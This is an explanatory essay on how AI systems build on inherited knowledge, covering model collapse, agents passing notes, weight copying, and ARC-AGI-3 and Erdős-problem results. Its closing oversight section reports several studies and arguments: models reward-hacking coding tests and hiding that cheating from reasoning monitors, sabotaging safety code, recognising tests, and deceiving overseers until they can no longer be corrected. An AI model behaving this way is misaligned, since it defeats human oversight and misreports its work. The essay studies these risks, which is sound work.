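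GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories in the language experiment, so the harm comes from repeatedly replacing a good source with imperfect copies, not from model-written text in itself. According to *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), later research found that collapse depends on how developers generate the data and how much human data they keep. One theoretical model, in *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, predicts that generations of learners can settle on a stable, well-structured dataset.

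Neither Shumailov nor Gerstgrasser checked whether the text in their experiments was correct or useful, but DeepSeek's researchers discarded R1-Zero's wrong solutions before training R1 on the rest. This kind of check can make good answers more common from one generation to the next, but it doesn't preserve rare knowledge that it doesn't cover.

### Written lessons

Agents built on language models can also leave notes for their successors, as Tessler's players did. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured how much of an agent's learning survives in a note, using 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. In one world, the agent faces two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials by whether they are off, dim, bright or blinking, but nothing on the screen explains this.

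The designers also wrote a correct note of at most 300 characters for each world. A test model reached the goal in 0.6% of its lives when it inherited nothing, and in 95.8% when it had the designers' note. The model therefore failed because it lacked knowledge that could fit in a note.

Liu then compared one agent that played eight lives and remembered all of them with a chain of eight agents that played one life each, each passing a 300-character note to the next. For all six models, the chain improved, but less than the single agent. Depending on the model, the chain lost between 19% and 48% of the gain that the single agent made from its full history. After eight generations, the chain performed about as well as the single agent had after four lives.

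When each new agent received the complete record of earlier lives, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing the agent made no difference. This would be more surprising with people, since every agent in the chain ran on the same network. Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. When writers could consult the full record but still had only 300 characters, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss on the worlds where the loss was greatest. For one model, these notes contained 47% of a world's rules, compared with 24% for ordinary notes.

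Suppose each life reveals the meaning of only one lamp signal. A writer who has seen only a dim lamp has little reason to mention it, so the next writer, who sees a blinking one, cannot connect the two. Someone with both records could work out the rule. Telling writers to record their evidence or keep a structured list of what they had confirmed made little difference. Keeping the original record worked because each generation could fill in what the last one left out, which is also why it prevents model collapse.

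Tessler's chains of people did not fall behind lone players in this way, but their messages could grow and they played different games. Liu's worlds also favour notes, because he included only worlds whose rules fit into 300 characters and that a model could master once it knew the rules. An agent might lose much more when passing on a skill that is hard to describe.

Experiments can easily overstate the benefit of inheritance if they lack a control group that inherits nothing. In *AgentGA* (2026), agents write code for competitions, and new agents can inherit their parents' files. The best solution so far improved in 75.0% of rounds with inheritance, compared with 15.5% when every agent started from scratch. But the agents that started from scratch also outranked AIDE, a rival system, because the program ran many of them and kept the best results. Much of AgentGA's advantage over AIDE therefore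 came from repeated attempts. Inheritance seems to have added to that advantage, though the evidence on final rankings is less certain.

Experiments on selection also need a control. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents could donate to one another and the more successful half advised the next generation. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those built on GPT-4o. These changes might reflect selection of good advice, or just the direction in which each model tends to change a strategy when it rewrites one. The newer study therefore added a neutral condition to separate the two explanations.

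In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents invented languages, and new agents learned some of these that they could not have constructed alone. The new agents resemble the chimpanzees that learned to use the peanut machine. The paper concludes that current models have the foundations for cumulative culture. That may be right, but further experiments are needed to find out whether successors keep improving what they inherit.

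### Copying a whole network

An agent that inherits a note or watches an expert still has to practise, but one that inherits a network's weights can immediately do everything its predecessor could, including things nobody knows how to describe. Sutton told Patel that every child has to learn about the world afresh, whereas a digital intelligence could do so once and serve as the starting point for the next. He thought avoiding this repetition would be much more important than learning from people.

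He returned to the idea in the Sequoia Capital conversation, where he said developers would copy an existing agent and let it keep learning instead of spending vast sums to retrain robots from the internet. This would be cumulative culture without social learning, because knowledge would grow from one agent to the next without any agent needing to imitate or be taught.

The proposal weakens the case for training each new agent on human text again. It doesn't determine how the first agent should learn, because a developer can copy a pretrained network just as easily as one that learned from scratch. DeepSeek, for example, started both R1-Zero and R1 from the same pretrained base model.

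Cook's results suggest a problem with copying an agent and letting the copy go on learning. The two are in effect one agent with a very long life, and that arrangement did worse in those experiments. The copy inherits its predecessor's early habits along with its skills. Sutton's own remedy, continual backprop, adds new random units throughout training. Cook and colleagues found that resetting layers helped, which makes this remedy more plausible, but their tasks were tiny, and nobody knows whether continual backprop would keep a large agent flexible over many generations.

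Combining what several copies of a network have learned is harder than making the copies. A hundred copies could each spend a day on a different job and together gain a hundred days' experience. But loading one copy's weights into another overwrites what the second has learned. Developers can instead collect the records from every copy and train one network on them all. Javed cited the code editor Cursor, which he understood to gather data from many users and update a shared model in one batch. He objected that a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with all the other users.

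Sutton expects future agents to face this problem themselves. An agent with spare computing power could expand its own mind, or send a copy to study something on the other side of the planet and report back. He didn't know which would be better, or whether the copy might change too much for the original to reabsorb it. He also warned Patel that what the copy brought back could contain viruses or hidden goals. If you built such material into your own thinking, he said, you could "lose your mind this way".

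Sutton offered this as a conjecture, but simpler systems already have the weakness he describes. Bhoopchand's agent learned a wrong route and kept following it. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that when agents pass their stored memories directly to their successors, a malicious entry can persist and influence later generations.

The danger depends on what the agents exchange. Liu could check a written note one statement at a time, but a network's weights don't divide into statements that anyone can test separately. An agent could use a form of critical social learning, testing its behaviour before and after absorbing a copy's knowledge and going back to its old weights if it did worse. This would detect a loss of skill on the tests, but it could miss a hidden goal that affected behaviour only in situations the tests left out.

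## What current frontier systems show

Cook and Liu gave their agents small, artificial tasks. Frontier systems, the most capable AI models of their time, face much harder ones, and their training combines inheritance with discovery. In *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced its flagship model in September 2026, OpenAI credits years of work on pretraining, RL and alignment (the effort to make a model behave as people intend). But OpenAI has not published the text, tasks or rewards it used. When such a model succeeds, we learn that inherited text and reward together can produce the ability, but not how much each contributed.

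### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games that test how a system learns in an unfamiliar setting. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games come with no instructions or stated aim. The player takes a turn, sees how the picture changes, and has to work out what the objects do and what counts as winning. People who played Frostbite without the manual had an easier start, since they knew they were trying to score points.

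*VISTA* (2026) explains that a player gets 100% credit for completing a level in as many actions as first-time human players. A player who needs more actions gets partial credit, one who needs fewer gets up to 115%, and an unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels count for more, and a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. For example, if a game has five levels with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, an agent that completes only the first three can score at most 6/15, or 40%, however few actions it uses.

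The foundation set the human standard by testing about 500 members of the public, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For each level, it took the median number of actions among those who completed it, which leaves out anyone who failed. People can solve every game in the set, though individual participants may not have solved them all.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March, every frontier model scored below 1% (The Decoder, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also stayed below 1% (The Decoder, *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 led on that harness with 81.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored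 70.3% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness that let it keep more of its earlier reasoning. In its most thorough setting, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize was surprised to find that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually finishes about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even when they eventually won.

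Some of the early failures may have had little to do with discovery. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five of the games, in which a model doesn't have to interpret a picture. People needed fewer steps than models in the original games, but not in the text versions. The text versions could not match the originals exactly, because some of the puzzles are spatial, but the result suggests that part of the human advantage came from interpreting the pictures better.

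A harness can also raise a score without the model learning anything. The Decoder reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness written by hand, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's writers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize's Standard harness avoids this problem by giving every model the same minimal interface. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, independent researchers complain that Astra's records rely on heavy prompt optimisation. That may help explain the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%, but it does not explain the rise to 62.7% well.

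The material Astra practised on beforehand matters more. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) linked the performance of reasoning models to how well their training covers a subject, and warned that this produces new forms of contamination. A developer who has never seen the test games could generate thousands of similar ones and train a model on them by RL. If Astra were trained this way, its skill would resemble AlphaGo Zero's at Go, but would cover a whole family of games.

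Even so, the scores are hard to reconcile with Silver and Sutton's claim that language models lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. Astra also seems to use a form of the ground truth that Sutton thinks language models lack. When researchers let it write and run code in a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

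Sutton could reasonably reply that these are closed worlds, like mathematics, where he had already conceded part of Patel's argument. ARC Prize says much the same about its games, which have fixed mechanics and definite goals, and does not claim that a perfect score would amount to general intelligence.

A network can solve a fair number of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, an older set, without first being trained as a language model. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of pictures, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new picture. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. The winner of the 2026 competition, which used open-source AI, scored 91.25% on the private leaderboard, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt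 internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). The two systems differ in too many ways for their scores to show how much pretraining helps.

### Open problems in mathematics

For every game in ARC-AGI-3, someone already knows how to win. Silver and Sutton are more interested in knowledge that nobody has. Unsolved mathematical problems are a convenient test of whether a system can discover it, because a program can check the answers.

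*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test of AI models on open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, picked 68 that he considered difficult and important from the 652 still open in August 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof.

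Four of the models solved none of the 68 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch made further attempts with larger budgets and different software setups, and Astra solved three more.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
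| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved none of the other 63 in 172 attempts, fewer than three per problem on average. If it had a one-in-five chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would still fail three times in a row about half the time, so it may be able to solve several more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 in computing.

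Lean's proof checker accepts a submission only if it proves the exact statement that Epoch supplied, or its negation, so the main remaining risk is that a conjecture was mistranslated into Lean. Fifty of the translations came from an existing public library, and AI produced the other 18, which Bloom reviewed, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). When Epoch announced the results, mathematicians had not yet studied the solutions closely enough to say how original the ideas in them were.

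Requiring a Lean proof probably makes the models look weaker than they are. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) counts an earlier AI result, on Erdős's unit distance problem, as a significant contribution to research. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet translated.

By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. AI companies have disclosed little about how many problems they tried or how much computing they used, so 17 out of 68 is not a success rate. Epoch's own run is smaller, but Epoch reports the failures too.

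None of the models could have memorised these proofs, because their training data ended before anyone had found one. A system that starts from human text can therefore produce new knowledge, at least where it can test its work. It still relies heavily on existing knowledge. Epoch gave each model an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, along with Lean's collection of proven theorems. A human mathematician would want similar resources, and nobody has tested the models without any of them.

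Two more famous results, both on problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars, suggest that the division of work between people and machines varies widely. Kristjan Port, a commentator on Estonian radio, describes them in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*. By his account, OpenAI said in September that some 10,000 agents had taken 88 hours to solve a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Mathematicians coordinated the process but did not contribute to the mathematics. In November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, on which he had worked for about six weeks with Anthropic's AI. He provided the initial strategy, and the AI later suggested several crucial steps.

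Several mathematicians and the Mathlib Initiative, an organisation that checks formal proofs, have confirmed the second proof. Neither result has yet completed the two years of scrutiny that the institute requires after publication. If both hold up, an expert's strategy was important to one and apparently unnecessary for the other, though the OpenAI agents had presumably learned many strategies from their training text.

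### What a model can learn with fixed weights

Astra learned the rules of games it had never seen without any change to its weights. Sutton complains that a language model's weights stay the same after release, but Astra could still learn from its context. A model bases each move on this context, which is the text and images available to it, and the context grows as the game goes on. How much the model learns depends heavily on how much of that context it keeps.

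ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model write notes and carry them forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the record gets too long, it condenses the earlier part, a process called compaction. The next table gives Astra's scores for different amounts of reasoning before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
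|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The weights are the same throughout. When the model keeps only its notes, more reasoning generally helps, perhaps because the model has to reconstruct what the notes leave out. When it keeps its earlier reasoning, how much it reasons hardly matters. On the games that Astra solved both ways, keeping the reasoning also cut its token use by about half.

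OpenAI had noticed the effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels with its reasoning retained and compaction switched on. Google's Gemini 4 Argon later showed a similar gap, scoring 49.8% on the Standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter.

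Liu's agents likewise did better with a full record than with short notes. Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won the 2026 ARC Prize for best paper, let a model write code to search a record of everything it had seen and done.

A model with fixed weights can learn a great deal within one game, but the model itself is the same when the game ends. If someone saves its notes, another copy can read them, much as Tessler's players read advice from their predecessors. Otherwise, the next copy starts with only the same weights.

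Notes also suit some kinds of knowledge better than others. The rules of a puzzle fit into a few lines, but written advice gave Colas's players little help in games that depended on quick reactions. Javed's new employee, who learns the habits of particular clients over months or years, would accumulate a far longer record than any of these games produces. It is still unknown whether searching such a record can replace changing the weights, and ARC-AGI-3 is too short to test this.

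### How inheritance and reward affect oversight

Pretraining gives a model human concepts and a human language to reason in, which makes its work easier for people to check. It also passes on human mistakes and prejudices, and predicting text better does not remove them, because they are part of the text. If 70% of the pages that answer a question repeat a myth, a model that predicts those pages perfectly will repeat the myth 70% of the time.

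Reward can correct a false belief if acting on that belief fails, but it also reinforces anything else that scores well, including cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model by RL on programming tasks, with automatic tests as the reward. The model learned to pass some of the tests without doing the work, and its written reasoning often made this explicit. A second, weaker model detected about 95% of two common kinds of cheating when it had access to that reasoning, compared with about 60% when it had only the first model's actions.

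Baker and his colleagues tried penalising the model whenever the monitor found signs of cheating. This helped somewhat at first, but with enough training the model kept cheating and stopped mentioning it.

To see why, suppose passing the tests earns 1 and getting caught deducts 1. Honest work passes 20% of the time, so it earns 0.2 on average. Cheating openly earns 1 − 1 = 0, less than honest work, but cheating without writing about it earns 1. Training will favour silent cheating as soon as the model happens to try it. Baker and his colleagues recommend leaving the reasoning out of the reward, even if developers then have to tolerate some misbehaviour they could otherwise train away.

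Anthropic found that a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks can also start to misbehave in other settings. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by RL on tasks where they knew such cheating was possible. After the model had learned to cheat, they asked it to work on code for safety research, and it tried to sabotage the work in about 12% of trials. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it acted as an agent.

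One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

The remedy suggests that inheritance and reward together produced the problem. In human writing, people who cheat often do other bad things. RL taught the model to cheat, and the text it had learned from apparently led it to associate cheating with other bad behavior. An agent trained from scratch would have no such associations, so its cheating might stay a narrow habit. But it also wouldn't understand what "acceptable" means, so the remedy would not work on it. The researchers supplied the documents and chose vulnerable tasks, so the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

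Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model. In November the company reported that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects such monitoring to have little value soon in the cases that matter most, though he grants that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage for now. OpenAI's findings do not establish whether RL caused the change, and a model might also recognise a test because it learned from text about AI safety.

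Astra's notes in the puzzle games are a milder example. Astra invented a compact notation for them, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a plan to adjust two mechanisms, which ARC Prize could decode with some effort. But the harness that brought Astra close to 100% preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read at all. DeepSeek faced a similar choice between readability and performance when it rewarded R1 for keeping to one language.

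### Is learning from experience safer?

Silver and Sutton acknowledge some of these dangers in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. An agent that acts on its own for months gives people fewer chances to step in, and one that stops thinking in human terms may be harder to understand. But they expect learning from experience to make AI safer in some respects. Unlike a fixed system, an agent that keeps learning could notice that its behaviour worries people and change it.

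They also think people could gradually correct a badly chosen reward. In their example of an agent whose goal is to make paperclips, any alarm among people would alter the reward long before the agent had used up the Earth's resources. Lastly, they point out that experiments in the physical world take time, which should limit how fast an AI can improve itself.

The last argument is stronger in some subjects than in others. A drug trial takes years however clever the researcher is, but Astra's two solutions in Epoch's official run took 15 and 16 hours and needed no physical experiment. AI research itself consists largely of mathematics and programming, although training a large model is slow. Waiting for experiments may therefore least delay the kind of work that could speed up everything else.

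Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects the most powerful systems to learn roughly as Sutton describes. But in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he thinks an agent built on the plan in "The Era of Experience" would by default be indifferent to people and willing to deceive them whenever that brought more reward. For example, a health assistant whose reward combines heart rate, sleep and the user's satisfaction could raise satisfaction by improving the user's health, but also by flattering the user or interfering with the measurements.

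Developers usually watch for such behaviour, adjust the reward and train again. Byrnes accepts that this works with today's agents. He expects it to fail once an agent can foresee the correction, because the agent then does better by behaving well until nobody can correct it. Human alarm would lead to a change in the reward only if the agent let people become alarmed and kept letting them make changes.

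Byrnes also warns against being reassured by the good behavior of language models. He thinks it comes mostly from imitating people, so an agent that learned mainly from reward would have no particular reason to behave the same way. If he is right, replacing human text with experience removes a safeguard as well as a limit. In Anthropic's experiment, a model that had read about ways of cheating began to misbehave more widely once RL had taught it to use them, which suggests that the safeguard can fail. Byrnes has shown that Silver and Sutton haven't supplied a better reward, but not that one is impossible. He thinks the problem may be solvable, and looks for ideas in the innate drives behind human compassion.

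Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues don't think imitation is safe either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a system trained to imitate people can pick up their goals along with their skills, including a wish to preserve itself and a readiness to deceive. A system trained by reward may pursue something its designers never intended, or seize control of the reward. Bengio and his colleagues think the danger in both cases comes from building agents, systems that pursue goals in the world, and they doubt that anyone knows how to make a highly capable agent safe.

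They propose a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own. It would form theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. Someone could also use it to guard an agent, by asking how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the risky ones. It would have to treat a sentence on the internet as something a person had some reason to write, whether or not the sentence is true. Sutton makes the same distinction between predicting what people say and predicting what will happen, but he wants the latter in order to build agents.

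Bengio and his colleagues offer this as a research plan, and much of it remains untested. One difficulty is that people want AI to do things for them. A user could ask a very good predictor which action would best achieve some goal, take that action, report the result and ask again. The user and the predictor together would then be an agent, even though the predictor would still have no goals of its own.
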